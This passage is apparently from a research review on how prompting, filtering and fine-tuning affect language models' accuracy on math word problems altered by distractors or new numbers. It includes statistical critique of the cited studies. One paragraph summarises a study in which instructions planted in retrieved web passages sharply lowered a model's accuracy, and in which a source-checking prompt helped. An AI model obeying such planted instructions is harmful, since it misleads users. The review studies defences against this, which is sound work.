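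There is little evidence on the effect of the number of exemplars. Mirzadeh and colleagues mention that changing the number made no significant difference in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. Shi and colleagues compared one exemplar with four, but the four used different problems from the one. Qiu and colleagues kept the total at 16 and changed only how many were perturbed, so their results concern the share of perturbed exemplars, not the total number.

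The only direct test of where to put perturbed exemplars used film reviews. With 24 of 32 exemplars perturbed, Llama-2-7B labelled 77.5% of clean sentences correctly when the perturbed exemplars came last, next to the question, and 81.1% when they came first. Qiu and colleagues took this as a sign that smaller models are influenced most by recent exemplars. But Llama-3.1-8B showed a much larger difference in the opposite direction, scoring 97.1% when the perturbed exemplars came last and 83.4% when they came first. A rule about position would therefore have to be specific to the model, and nobody has tested one on arithmetic.

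## Do instructions, restructured prompts and checking help?

A user can also keep the same exemplar problems and change how the model works through a problem, for example by changing the format of its solutions, adding an instruction or making it sort the facts before it calculates. The best evidence on solution formats comes from Długosz and colleagues, who retested the eight models whose accuracy fell significantly on GSM-Symbolic, using four new prompts.

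### Five ways to write out a solution

All five prompts contain the same eight solved problems, but the opening line and the form of the solutions differ. In the original prompt, a few sentences of reasoning follow the phrase "Let's think step by step". The simple prose prompt omits that phrase and describes each calculation before doing it ("First, calculate..."). The structured prose prompt also lists the given quantities and states what to find. For Natalia's problem, it would list 48 clips in April and half as many in May, name the total as the quantity to find, and then calculate 48/2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72. With the two code prompts, simple and structured, the model has to write a Python function, which a computer then runs.

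Five of the eight models (Gemma-2-9B, Mathstral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct) showed no significant drop from originals to variants with any of the new prompts. The drop may have stopped being significant because the models did better on the variants or worse on the originals, or because the estimates became less certain. The table shows the five models' average scores, calculated from the published figures, alongside the scores of Phi-2, which had the largest drop.

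| Format | Five models: originals | Five models: variants | Phi-2: originals | Phi-2: variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 54.6% | 46.8% | 60.0% | 39.7% |
| Simple prose | 42.2% | 39.4% | 45.0% | 37.0% |
| Structured prose | 46.0% | 43.9% | 63.0% | 46.0% |
| Simple code | 55.8% | 56.8% | 63.0% | 66.6% |
| Structured code | 57.0% | 56.4% | 66.0% | 63.8% |

Simple prose narrowed the gap between originals and variants because scores fell more on the originals. All five models scored lower on the originals than with the original prompt, and the average on the variants fell too. Llama-3-8B accounts for much of this, but without it the average still falls by 7 points on the originals and 1.5 on the variants.

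Structured prose looks almost as bad in the table only because of Llama-3-8B. On average, the other four models gained 5 points on the variants and lost 1 on the originals. Gemma-2-9B did best, rising from 61.1% to 71.2% on the variants.

The code prompts raised accuracy on the variants for all five models, by about 10 points on average. Average accuracy on the originals rose by only 1 or 2 points. Gemma-7B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct gained 16 to 18 points on the variants, and the other three models gained between 2 and 8.

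Greater uncertainty explained little of the loss of significance overall. On the log-odds scale, the five models' 95% intervals were on average at most about a tenth wider than with the original prompt. In some cases, though, significance disappeared while the effect stayed the same. The odds ratio for Gemma-7B-it was 0.50 with both the original prompt and simple code, but the upper end of the interval rose from 0.97 to 1.04. Its accuracy was still 6.4 points lower on the variants.

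Selection may also have helped to shrink the gaps. Długosz and colleagues chose models to retest because those models had shown a large drop, measured from a single set of 100 answers to the originals. Some of that drop was probably luck, so the gap would tend to narrow under any new prompt, even one that didn't help. This objection applies less to the gains on the variants, because those scores are averages across 5,000 questions.

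### When the format gets in the way

Llama-3-8B's score fell from 55% on the originals to 21% with simple prose and 16% with structured prose, and many of its answers were empty. Długosz and colleagues compare this to people's difficulty doing two tasks at once, since the model has to follow an unfamiliar format while solving a problem.

However, Llama-3-8B scored 49% with structured code, which is at least as rigid as structured prose. The cause may be how the prompts end. The original prompt ends with "Let's think step by step" and the code prompts end with the first line of the function, so both begin the answer for the model. The prose prompts end with only "A:". Llama-3-8B was not trained to follow instructions, and it may have continued with blank space. If so, adding a few opening words to the answer would recover most of the lost accuracy.

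### Code fixes the calculation but not the plan

Phi-2's results are the clearest evidence that code can remove calculation errors. With either code prompt, its accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to over 63%, and the drop in accuracy from the originals to the variants was no longer significant. The drop remained significant with both kinds of prose. Code did not help every model. With simple code, Phi-3.5-mini scored 81.0% on the originals and 76.6% on the variants, a drop that was only just significant.

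A program can also run without crashing and still give a wrong answer because its plan is wrong. In the problem about Oliver's kiwis, a function that returns 44 + 58 + (2 × 44 − 5) gives 185, which is incorrect. Most of the errors that Długosz and colleagues recorded with the code prompts came from functions that ran but returned the wrong number.

Tests with distractors gave similar results. Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, compared exemplars solved by programs with exemplars solved in prose, using GPT-3.5-Turbo. Programs raised accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 76.4% to 79.5%. On GSM-IC, they lowered it from 86.8% to 85.2% for two-step problems and raised it from 81.4% to 84.7% for longer ones. So programs helped slightly in general but gave no consistent extra protection against distractors. In Shi and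 colleagues' original GSM-IC test, programs did worse than a chain of thought.

### Deleting the distractor

Other methods deal with the distractor before the model starts to calculate. In a test problem from Wu and colleagues, a cobbler can mend 3 pairs of shoes an hour. He works 8 hours a day from Monday to Thursday, and from 8 to 11 a.m. on Friday. The problem also includes an irrelevant remark that Tom repaired 10 more umbrellas than the cobbler last week. The model must find how many pairs of shoes the cobbler can mend in a week. He works 35 hours, so the answer is 105.

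Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models*, proposed a filter that would handle this problem in three steps:

1. The model splits the problem into clauses, judges whether each is relevant and gives its reasons. Here it should single out the sentence about Tom.
2. A second prompt has the model rewrite the problem without that sentence.
3. The model solves the shortened problem.

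They tested it on GSMIR, a set they built from 500 GSM8K problems. Its distractors fit the story more closely than most of those in GSM-IC. For example, after a statement that Enrique sold 6 shirts, one distractor adds that he thinks selling an average of 7 shirts a day would be most profitable. The published counts imply about 2,000 altered problems. The table shows accuracy for two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the second of which accepts longer prompts.

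| Model and prompt | Originals | With distractor | Told to ignore it | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, chain of thought | 79.3% | 50.2% | 48.4% | 74.9% |
| Standard, no exemplars | 75.6% | 52.0% | 58.9% | 71.0% |
| Long-prompt, chain of thought | 77.8% | 55.2% | 43.6% | 64.8% |
| Long-prompt, no exemplars | 77.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% | 70.2% |

The filter recovered between 42% and 85% of the lost accuracy in these four settings. A plain instruction to ignore irrelevant information had helped on GSM-IC, but it lowered accuracy in three of these four settings and in seven of the eight that Jiang and colleagues tried overall. They suspect that the model, told to ignore information without first analysing it, also ignored context it needed.

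The two chain-of-thought prompts already contained ten exemplars, six of which came from GSM-IC and so included distractors. Yet these prompts did about as well on GSMIR as prompts with no exemplars, which is further evidence that perturbed exemplars give little protection against distractors unlike their own.

Jiang and colleagues also asked the model whether each problem contained an irrelevant detail, or distractor. When the model used a chain of thought, adding distractors turned 538 correct answers into wrong ones, and it identified the distractor in 70% of these cases. They conclude that the model recognises irrelevant information but can't exclude it. A simpler reading is that it doesn't check for irrelevant information unless prompted to. It identified distractors about equally often across the whole set (73% to 75%), so this ability hardly predicts which problems it will get wrong.

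The filter takes three calls to the model per question, and the first call includes ten worked demonstrations. It found the distractor in 79% of the altered problems, found nothing in 19%, and picked out something else in 2.2%. There are no results for the filter on clean problems, where any fact it removes may be needed to solve the problem.

*Robustness of Prompting* (2025) applies a similar idea to misspelt problems, using one prompt to correct spelling and grammar and another to solve the corrected text.

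### Marking a fact instead of deleting it

Deleting the facts a model judges irrelevant can remove ones the problem needs. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo check the facts in the cobbler problem, it correctly called Tom's umbrellas irrelevant but said the same of the cobbler's Friday hours. With both deleted, correct reasoning would give 96, but the model made a further mistake and answered 24. When the facts stayed in the problem and the prompt only added the model's verdicts on them, the model used the Friday hours anyway and got the correct answer, 105.

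Their method, I³C, begins with a small language model that compares the meaning of each fact with that of the question and the other facts. Any fact with a low similarity score goes to the main model, which judges whether it is relevant. The prompt then includes these judgements and an instruction to ignore irrelevant facts. The first stage is deliberately cautious, sending on 98.6% of the real distractors but also so many useful facts that the main model has to check two-thirds of all the facts in the problem.

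GPT-3.5-Turbo, working step by step without exemplars, gave these results. SingleEq is an older collection of simple problems without distractors.

| Prompt | GSM-IC, two steps | GSM-IC, more steps | GSM8K | SingleEq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.0% | 82.0% | 78.6% | 90.3% |
| Plain instruction to ignore | 89.2% | 84.4% | 77.7% | 94.4% |
| Delete what the check rejects | 89.2% | 84.8% | – | – |
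| Keep it, but add the verdicts | 92.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 97.8% |

Keeping the facts scored about 4 points higher than deleting them. But the method raised scores more on SingleEq, which has no distractors, than on either set with distractors, so most of the benefit for this model looks like a general improvement in problem-solving. With the older text-davinci-003, the method added 14.0 and 8.9 points on the two GSM-IC sets, compared with 0.5 on GSM8K and 4.2 on SingleEq, so it did protect that model against distractors specifically.

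The checks probably improve accuracy generally because they contain attempts at the solution. In a printed example about an actress, the model was supposed to judge whether two facts were relevant, but it worked out an answer both times, once wrongly and once correctly. The effect is clearest when text-davinci-003 had to answer without showing its working. Adding the checks then raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 15.0% to 49.7%, presumably because they supplied the missing reasoning.

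The method requires an average of 2.18 extra calls per problem. Wu and colleagues found that, with an exemplar-based prompt, it was about as accurate as self-consistency over ten samples and took a quarter to half the time. But weak models can lose accuracy on ordinary problems. With exemplars in the prompt, the 20-billion-parameter UL2 gained 7.6 points on two-step GSM-IC problems but lost 3.0 on GSM8K and 3.6 on SVAMP.

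Its similarity stage may also miss distractors that fit the story. *DAGGER* includes events that involve the main characters but leave the answer unchanged. In Natalia's problem, for example, she might lend a friend five clips and get them back. Such a sentence is close in meaning to the rest of the problem, so a similarity score would probably not distinguish it.

### Mapping how the facts relate

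*DIMSUM* (Sharma, Barman and colleagues, 2025) describes how each statement relates to the others instead of sorting facts into relevant and irrelevant. Guided by ten hand-annotated examples, Llama 3.1 70B numbers the statements and labels the links between them. "Narration" means that one event follows another, "elaboration" that a statement adds detail, and "background" that it gives context the calculation doesn't need.

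The outline of the problem about Oliver's kiwis divides it into Friday's fruit (P1), Saturday's fruit (P2), Sunday's fruit (P3), the five smaller kiwis (P4) and the question (P5). It links P1 to P2, P2 to P3 and P3 to P5 as narration, and P4 to P3 as background. Given this outline, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the small kiwis were already part of Sunday's total and correctly answered 190. Without an outline, Llama3-8B and o1-mini had answered 185 in Mirzadeh and colleagues' test.

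Sharma and colleagues report that all their models ignored the background information in such examples, but they give no accuracy figures for problems with distractors. They left out GSM-IC because its added sentences, such as one about a brother's shoe size, have no natural link to the rest of the story. They measured accuracy on longer GSM8K problems and on versions with new numbers, new wording or a new story. Each cell shows accuracy without the outline, then with it.

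| Model | Originals | New numbers | New wording | New story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 18.4%, 48.2% | 12.1%, 41.4% | 10.1%, 42.4% | 9.1%, 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2%, 88.2% | 73.7%, 77.8% | 56.6%, 75.7% | 32.3%, 71.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.0%, 98.3% | 94.9%, 97.0% | 80.8%, 91.9% | 59.6%, 89.9% |

The outline also raised accuracy on the original problems, and it narrowed the gap between them and the variants. Averaged over the three kinds of change, the 70B model's normalised accuracy rose from 82% to 95%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 99 problems of each kind, but the 30-point gain on the new stories is far too large to be due to chance.

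The size of the drop without the outline is more doubtful. The 70B model lost 36 points when the story changed, whereas the newer models in *GSM-SEM* lost 2.3 on average on comparable rewrites of GSM8K. In one printed answer without an outline, the 70B model correctly calculated that a parcel weighed 18 pounds. It then used 42 pounds, a number found nowhere in the problem, as the known final weight and answered 21. Something in the basic set-up may have lowered the model's scores, which would exaggerate the benefit of the outline.

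Part of the smaller models' gain comes from the 70B model, which wrote every outline. With these outlines, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.1% on the variants, but the 70B model scored 78.4% without any. Anyone who can run the 70B model would therefore get slightly higher accuracy by asking it for the answer directly. If the 70B model labels a needed fact as background, the solver will probably leave that fact out, just as it would if the fact had been wrongly deleted from the problem. This is an inference, as Sharma and colleagues published no count of faulty outlines.

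### Checking sources is not checking arithmetic

A related method has been tried only on factual questions. Wang, Hosseini and Feizi (2025), in *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought*, gave 18 models ten passages from a web search, one of which contained a false claim or a planted instruction. Their exemplars showed the models how to list the relevant passages, then the reliable ones, before answering. With planted instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of 100 questions fell from 60% to 3% under ordinary prompting, but only from 63% to 50% with the extra steps. On average, the extra steps hardly changed accuracy when no passage had been corrupted.

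This may not carry over to word problems. When several passages confirm the same fact, a model can spot one that disagrees. But a word problem usually gives each quantity only once, such as the number of kiwis Oliver picked on Friday, so the model has nothing to compare it with.

### What voting can't correct

Self-consistency samples several solutions and takes the most common answer, so it does not depend on judging which facts matter. It was the strongest defence in Shi and colleagues' GSM-IC test. It works when wrong answers are in the minority or differ from one another. If the model gives the correct answer to the kiwi problem, 190, in 60% of its solutions and 185 in the rest, a vote over 21 independent solutions is right 83% of the time. If it gives 190 in only 40% of them, the vote is right 17% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

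The GSM-IC results are consistent with this, since the errors that remained after voting were concentrated in certain problems. Sampling more solutions would not help with those problems. A filter or an outline might, because it changes the text that every solution starts from, but a mistake in that text would then affect every solution.

### When a filter is worth using

Whether a filter helps overall depends on how common distractors are. If it raises accuracy by r points on problems with a distractor and lowers it by c points on clean ones, it raises total accuracy only if the share of problems with a distractor is greater than c/(r + c).

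In Jiang and colleagues' best result, r was 24.7. Nobody has measured c, but if the filter removed a needed fact from 2.2% of clean problems and each removal turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the filter would break even when about 8% of problems contained an irrelevant fact. Wu and colleagues found an irrelevant fact in 6.2% of GSM8K test problems, so on that collection the filter could lose slightly more correct answers than it gained.

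All the models in the arithmetic tests above date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have less to gain. In Xu and colleagues' 2026 test, new names and a distractor together lowered Gemini 3.0 Pro's score by only 1.8 points in English. With the same c, even a filter that recovered all 1.8 points would help overall only if more than half of the problems contained distractors. A newer model would probably also delete fewer needed facts, which would lower that threshold.

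## What does fine-tuning on perturbed problems achieve?

Developers can also try to build the protection into the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Adversarial data augmentation puts perturbed problems into that set. In its supervised form it has four steps:

1. Generate variants of ordinary problems. Natalia's problem might gain the sentence "Her brother sold 15 badges in April."
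2. Confirm or recalculate the answer. The badges leave it at 72, but a new number would change it.
3. Write a worked solution, which here adds 48 and 24 and leaves out the badges.
4. Train the model to reproduce that solution when it sees the problem.

The last step adjusts the weights to lower the loss

L = −Σ log p(s_t | problem, s_1, …, s_(t−1)),

where s_t is the t-th token of the written solution. The loss falls as the model gives each next token of that solution a higher probability. The model therefore learns to imitate solutions that somebody else wrote. It also imitates mistakes, so a "distractor" that accidentally changes the answer teaches the model a wrong solution.

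Any extra training on word problems may raise accuracy, so researchers have to compare fine-tuning on perturbed problems with fine-tuning on the same problems in their original form to find out what the perturbations add.

### Early experiments on small solvers

The approach predates the use of large language models for word problems. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Math Word Problem Solvers* (Kumar, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) attacked three small neural networks that turned a problem into an equation such as X = 5 + 7. One attack moved the question to the start of the problem. The other paraphrased every sentence and tried combinations of paraphrases until the solver failed. On the MAWPS collection, the accuracy of the best solver, Graph2Tree, fell from 83.7% to 35.6% under the first attack and to 25.5% under the second.

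They then added perturbed problems to the training data, retrained the solvers and attacked them again. Graph2Tree now scored 54.9% and 42.3%. But a version that started with word representations from BERT, a Google model trained on a large body of text, scored 65.6% and 45.5% without training on any perturbed problems. Using BERT helped more than adding perturbed problems for all three solvers, under both attacks and on both collections.

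In the follow-up *Practice Makes a Solver Perfect*, Kumar, Maheshwary and Pudi (2022) made the training sets about four and a half times as large. They generated candidates by swapping names and synonyms, moving questions, and translating problems into Russian and back. For each problem, they kept the candidate that stayed close in meaning to the original but gave an existing solver a high loss. Graph2Tree's accuracy on MAWPS, now with BERT, rose from 88.7% to 93.5%. Candidates picked at random raised it only to 89.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing hard ones.

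Two things weaken this result. Human reviewers judged that between 6% and 11% of the variants no longer matched their equations. The test also used cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set. If variants of one problem fell on both sides of a split, the solvers trained on near-copies of their test problems. On the separate SVAMP collection, Graph2Tree's accuracy rose only from 41.2% to 43.8%, a gain of 1.2 standard errors on 1,000 problems.

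### Adding irrelevant weights and volumes

Anyone fine-tuning a language model needs full solutions as well as equations. Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Through the Noise*, produced them for PROBLEMATHIC, the collection from which Qiu and colleagues later took their Llama-2 exemplars. Their distractors are extra quantities that follow three rules:

- The new quantity must not be related to, or derived from, anything already in the problem.
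- It must not share a physical unit with any existing quantity.
- The added text must not give new figures for the existing quantities.

A language model applied the rules in two prompts. It was prompted first to choose a type of quantity from a list of eight, including weight, volume and temperature, and invent a starting and a final value, and then to work these into the story. In one resulting problem, a pet shop has 600 bags of dog food and 327 of cat food. In the added text, the dog food weighs 50 kg and everything together weighs 100 kg. The question is how many more bags of dog food than cat food there are, so the weights are irrelevant and the answer is 273.

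Two of the researchers graded a random tenth of the generated problems. The added text made the recorded answer wrong in 6% of the graded problems and revealed part of the calculation in 18%. The group removed the worst problems it found, but similar ones probably remained in the ungraded nine-tenths.

GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The group then fine-tuned three models on clean problems, perturbed ones or both. It did this separately for simple problems (one operation) and complex ones (several). The training sets had only 1,313 and 613 problems. The table shows accuracy on test problems with distractors, which people wrote by hand.

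| Model | Simple: clean training | Simple: perturbed | Simple: both | Complex: clean training | Complex: perturbed | Complex: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 42.6% | 50.8% | 44.0% | 22.0% | 28.4% | 22.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.1% | 50.8% | 38.5% | 22.9% | 27.6% | 23.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 62.3% | 60.7% | 63.9% | 19.3% | 29.4% | 18.3% |

Compared with training on clean problems, training on perturbed problems raised accuracy on perturbed test problems by an average of 7.1 points on each set. The paper reports an average gain of 8.19 points for the simple set, but its scores give 7.1, and 8.2 is the gain for Llama-2 7B alone. Average accuracy on clean test problems hardly changed, falling 0.4 points on the simple set and rising 1.8 on the complex one.

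These tests are very small. Judging by the percentages, they contain 61 simple problems with distractors and 109 complex ones, so Llama-2 13B's decline on the simple set is a difference of one problem, 37 correct instead of 38. None of the five gains reaches two standard errors by itself. All six changes together come to about 2.3 standard errors if we treat them as independent, which they aren't quite, because the three models answered the same questions. The scores are averages over five runs, but averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which problems are in the test.

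### Why did mixing the data help so little?

Training on both clean and perturbed problems raised accuracy on problems with distractors by only 1.8 points on the simple set and 0.1 on the complex one. This is odd, since the training data included all the perturbed problems.

The written solutions may explain it. In the perturbed training examples, GPT-4's solution states which quantity is irrelevant and lists the relevant ones before calculating. The clean examples have no irrelevant quantity to identify. Perturbed training may therefore have taught the models to sort the facts first, and the clean half of the mixture may have weakened that habit. If so, some of the 7 points came from the form of the solutions rather than from exposure to distractors. A control group trained on clean problems whose solutions also list the relevant quantities first would have separated the two effects.

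The fine-tuned models were also weak on clean problems. After fine-tuning, Llama-2 13B solved 20% to 29% of the clean complex problems. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, a chat version of the same model solved 56% of PROBLEMATHIC's clean complex problems with 16 clean exemplars in the prompt. The two set-ups differ in several ways, but a model that can reach 56% with a good prompt has room to improve for reasons unrelated to distractors.

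### Exemplars gave gains of a similar size

Anantheswaran and colleagues did not fine-tune larger models, but they did give nine of them, from the 21-billion-parameter Reka Flash to Gemini 1.5 Pro, one or two exemplars on the same tests. They do not state whether those exemplars contained distractors. The table gives averages over the nine models, calculated from the published scores. (Two scores for Llama-2 70B look swapped, which would change the averages in the last row by about a point at most.)

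| Exemplars | Simple: clean | Simple: distractor | Complex: clean | Complex: distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 52.8% | 63.0% | 49.4% |
| One | 88.5% | 61.6% | 71.7% | 52.9% |
| Two | 87.2% | 63.8% | 70.3% | 55.5% |

Two exemplars in the prompt raised accuracy on problems with distractors by 11 points on the simple set and 6 on the complex one, about as much as fine-tuning did for the smaller models. On the simple set, the gain was much larger with distractors than without, which suggests that the exemplars gave some protection against distractors specifically. On the complex set, accuracy rose at least as much on clean problems as on those with distractors.

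The group also used its two prompts to add distractors to GSM8K and tested five of the nine models on the resulting dataset, GSM-8K-Adv. Here the exemplars seem to have improved problem-solving in general. With two exemplars, average accuracy rose from 55.3% to 61.5% on the original problems and from 50.7% to 57.4% on those with distractors, so the gap narrowed only from 4.6 points to 4.1.

### Problems built from a graph

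Yang and colleagues used GSM-DC, the benchmark of artificial shop-counting problems, to study how the amount of distraction in the training data matters. Small hand-written tests can't show this, but GSM-DC can because a program generates its problems and checks every step of the solutions.

Each problem starts as a graph in which the nodes are quantities and the arrows show which quantities depend on which. In one example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, which makes 4, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets, which makes 16. All arithmetic is modulo 5, meaning that only the remainder after division by 5 is kept, so the recorded answer is 1.

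The program then adds quantities as distractors, such as a number of seafood supermarkets equal to the sum of the other three. This sum is calculated from quantities in the solution, but the solution doesn't need it. A solution counts as correct only if every equation is right and uses only quantities already defined.

Before training anything, Yang and colleagues measured how errors grow in existing models. They describe the error rate E as roughly a power of the number of distractors m:

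E ∝ m^δ.

The reported exponent δ for Grok-3-Beta is 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. An exponent of 0.49 would mean that fifteen distractors cause 3.8 times as many errors as one. But the model's error rate on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13. The formula is therefore doubtful, although accuracy clearly fell as distractors were added, and it fell faster on longer problems.

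### Changing all the weights or only a few

All the training experiments used one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and 30,000 problems with solutions. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of training it. The first, which they call continued pretraining, updates every weight. The second is low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

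W + BA.

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 65,000, and training changes only these. LoRA takes fewer computing resources, but it limits how much the model can change.

On problems with distractors, full training did much better than LoRA when the training data was clean. The gap narrowed when the training data also contained distractors. Yang and colleagues conclude that full training makes a model more robust even when the training data contains no distractors. Full training may instead have taught the model more about these unusual problems, which use modular arithmetic and a fixed solution format. Even after full training on clean data, the model was not robust, since distractors cut its accuracy by more than half.

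### How many distractors should the training data contain?

The most informative part of the study tested models on problems of up to 22 steps after training them on problems of up to 15.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps: clean test | Up to 15 steps: distractors | 16–22 steps: clean test | 16–22 steps: distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Few | 67.3% | 64.8% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
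| Medium | 69.4% | 65.8% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Many | 82.3% | 78.0% | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| A mixture | 78.1% | 73.2% | 15.6% | 15.3% |

Within the training range, the accuracy of the model trained on many distractors fell by only 4 points when the test problems contained them, while that of the model trained on clean problems fell by 46. Normalised accuracy was 95% for the first model and 44% for the second. Training on distractors did not reduce accuracy on clean problems. The effect is far larger than any in the PROBLEMATHIC experiments, and it was measured on thousands of test problems.

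The results for few and medium distractors are harder to explain. Models trained in these two settings did much worse on clean problems than the model trained on clean data. Yet by the published definitions, the "few" setting adds no distractors to problems of 11 or more steps, so much of that training data was effectively clean. The training sets may have differed in something besides distractors, or one training run may have gone worse than another. The scores are reported without an estimate of variation between runs. An unexplained difference of 15 points makes the ranking of the methods less certain, but it is too small to account for the 42-point advantage of training with many distractors over clean training.

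### Beyond the training range

On problems longer than any in training, even the best model solved fewer than one in five. The models trained with few or a medium number of distractors did worse than the one trained on clean problems.

These longer tests measure how well models handle length more than how well they resist distraction. A large graph leaves little room for extra quantities, so at 16 to 21 steps a third of the supposedly perturbed problems contain no distractor and another third contain exactly one. The published scores for each length also show that the benefit nearly disappeared beyond 16 steps. At 16 steps, one more than in training, the model trained on the mixture scored 33.3% and the model trained on clean problems scored 22.0%. From 17 to 22 steps, they averaged 12.4% and 11.7%.

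Yang and colleagues then added a second model that scores partial solutions. They trained it on sample solutions in which a program had found the first mistake and marked the steps before it as good and the rest as bad. At answer time, the solver proposes several versions of the next step, the scoring model ranks them and the search continues from the best. On the longer problems, this raised accuracy from 18.6% to 24.2% for the model trained on many distractors and from 7.2% to 13.5% for the one trained on medium distractors. Within the training range, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 4.3 points.

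The study lacks a fair comparison, which would give self-consistency the same amount of computation. The method would also be hard to apply to ordinary word problems, because no program can reliably find the first mistake in a solution to one.

### Training on plain arithmetic

Distractors test whether a model picks the right facts. When only the numbers change, a model may plan correctly and still miscalculate. Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025), in *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, describe a model that worked out that Dylan bought 6 + 38 fish sausages but gave the total as 42. They tried to fix such errors with 1.3 million computer-generated exercises, such as 90352 − 19621, which contain no story and no perturbation.

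They trained GPT2-Large, a small model from 2019, on a general collection of nearly a million instructions and answers, with or without the exercises. They then tested it on the 100 GSM-Symbolic originals and on 50 versions of each with new numbers.

| Training data and answering method | Originals | New numbers | Relative drop | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, vote over eight answers | 15.3% | 8.5% | 44.4% | 6.8 |
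| With arithmetic, vote over eight answers | 22.0% | 16.3% | 25.9% | 5.7 |
| Instructions only, single answer | 10.0% | 6.8% | 32.0% | 3.2 |
| With arithmetic, single answer | 17.0% | 13.3% | 21.8% | 3.7 |

Arithmetic training almost doubled accuracy on problems with new numbers, which is useful in itself, but the evidence that it made the model more robust is weaker. The relative drop in accuracy from the original problems to the new ones shrank mainly because accuracy on the originals rose. In percentage points, the drop hardly changed with voting and grew slightly with single answers.

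The relative drop is also very sensitive to the score on the 100 originals. Phi-2 scored 53% on them in the first GSM-Symbolic study and 60% when Długosz and colleagues reran it, while its score on the variants changed by less than 2 points. Its relative drop rose from 22% to 34% without any training in between. Luck could easily account for much of a change from 44.4% to 25.9% in a model that solves about 20 of the originals.

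The exercises were not a substitute for general training data. When Gangwar and colleagues removed a tenth of the general data to make room for them, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 12.6%, below the 15.0% the model reached without any arithmetic training. When they added the exercises to the full general data, the model's ability to follow instructions barely changed, but its average accuracy on a set of other reasoning tasks fell from 19.0% to 18.0%. On one of these tasks, judging whether a series of movements leads back to the start, accuracy fell from 58% to 42%.

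### Newer models can lose abilities

The models above are small or old, and a strong reasoning model has more ability that fine-tuning could damage. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) trained three reasoning models on a mixture of clean questions and questions surrounded by irrelevant documents, old chats or misleading passages. They then tested the models on 11 benchmarks, including the 2025 AIME competition problems.

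Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score across all 11 benchmarks in eight of the nine combinations of model and distractor. On AIME with an irrelevant document in the prompt, it lowered the score of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 60.1% to 38.4% and that of Qwen3-4B from 18.7% to 11.3%. The third model, a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, improved on AIME from 31.1% to 33.3% with an irrelevant document and from 26.7% to 40.0% with misleading passages. Reinforcement learning on the same data mostly did better than supervised fine-tuning.

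Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities the model already had. That fits the size of the losses, but the results don't include two controls: the fine-tuned models' scores on clean problems, and the scores of a model fine-tuned on the same material without distractors. The losses could therefore come mainly from the quality of the written answers used in training rather than from the distractors.

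Too much training can also narrow what a model learns. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) fine-tuned Gemma2 27B on GSM8K and tested it on pairs of problems in which the answer to the first is a number in the second. Accuracy on these pairs rose over the first 100 training steps but had fallen by step 400, while accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems was still rising.

### Did the training carry over to other perturbations?

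A model can do well on distractors like those in its training data by learning a shortcut. In PROBLEMATHIC's generated training problems, the irrelevant quantity is typically a weight, a volume or another physical measurement, while the question is often about a count or a price. A model could learn to ignore measurements, but this shortcut would fail on questions about weight.

The hand-written test partly guards against this. In one problem, Victor uses brown sugar for brownies and for cookies, and the question is about the brownies only. The sugar for the cookies has the same unit as the relevant quantity, so the training rules would have excluded it. But only 18 of the 120 distractors that Anantheswaran and colleagues classified are of this kind, and they report no separate scores for this kind.

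In its other test, the group kept the same kind of distractor. It fine-tuned the three models on MultiArith problems, with or without added quantities. Training on perturbed problems raised accuracy on perturbed MultiArith problems by 6.5 to 13.6 points, but Llama-2 13B lost 4.5 points on clean ones. All the scores were below 40%, although MultiArith is an easy collection, so the models were again weak to begin with.

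GSM-DC shows the clearest protection, but its test of transfer is the narrowest. The longer problems changed the number of steps but kept the same sentence patterns, solution format and modular arithmetic. Yang and colleagues did not test the trained model on ordinary word problems. If it still worked modulo 5 on those, it would answer Natalia's problem with 2 instead of 72.

Arithmetic training was tested most broadly, on GSM-Plus, which changes numbers, operations and wording and adds distractors. It raised GPT2-Large's accuracy there from 9.4% to 11.4% with voting. Accuracy on the original GSM8K problems also rose, from 17.3% to 19.6%, so normalised accuracy only went from 54% to 58%. Gangwar and colleagues found a smaller relative drop for changed numbers, which practice at calculating should help with. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports typical gains of about half a point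 for perturbed instructions on general tasks.

None of these studies trained a model on distractors alone and then tested whether it handled changed numbers or relations better or worse than before. Because distractors never affect the answer, such training could teach a model to stick to a familiar method, which is the mistake that MATH-Perturb's hard modifications expose.

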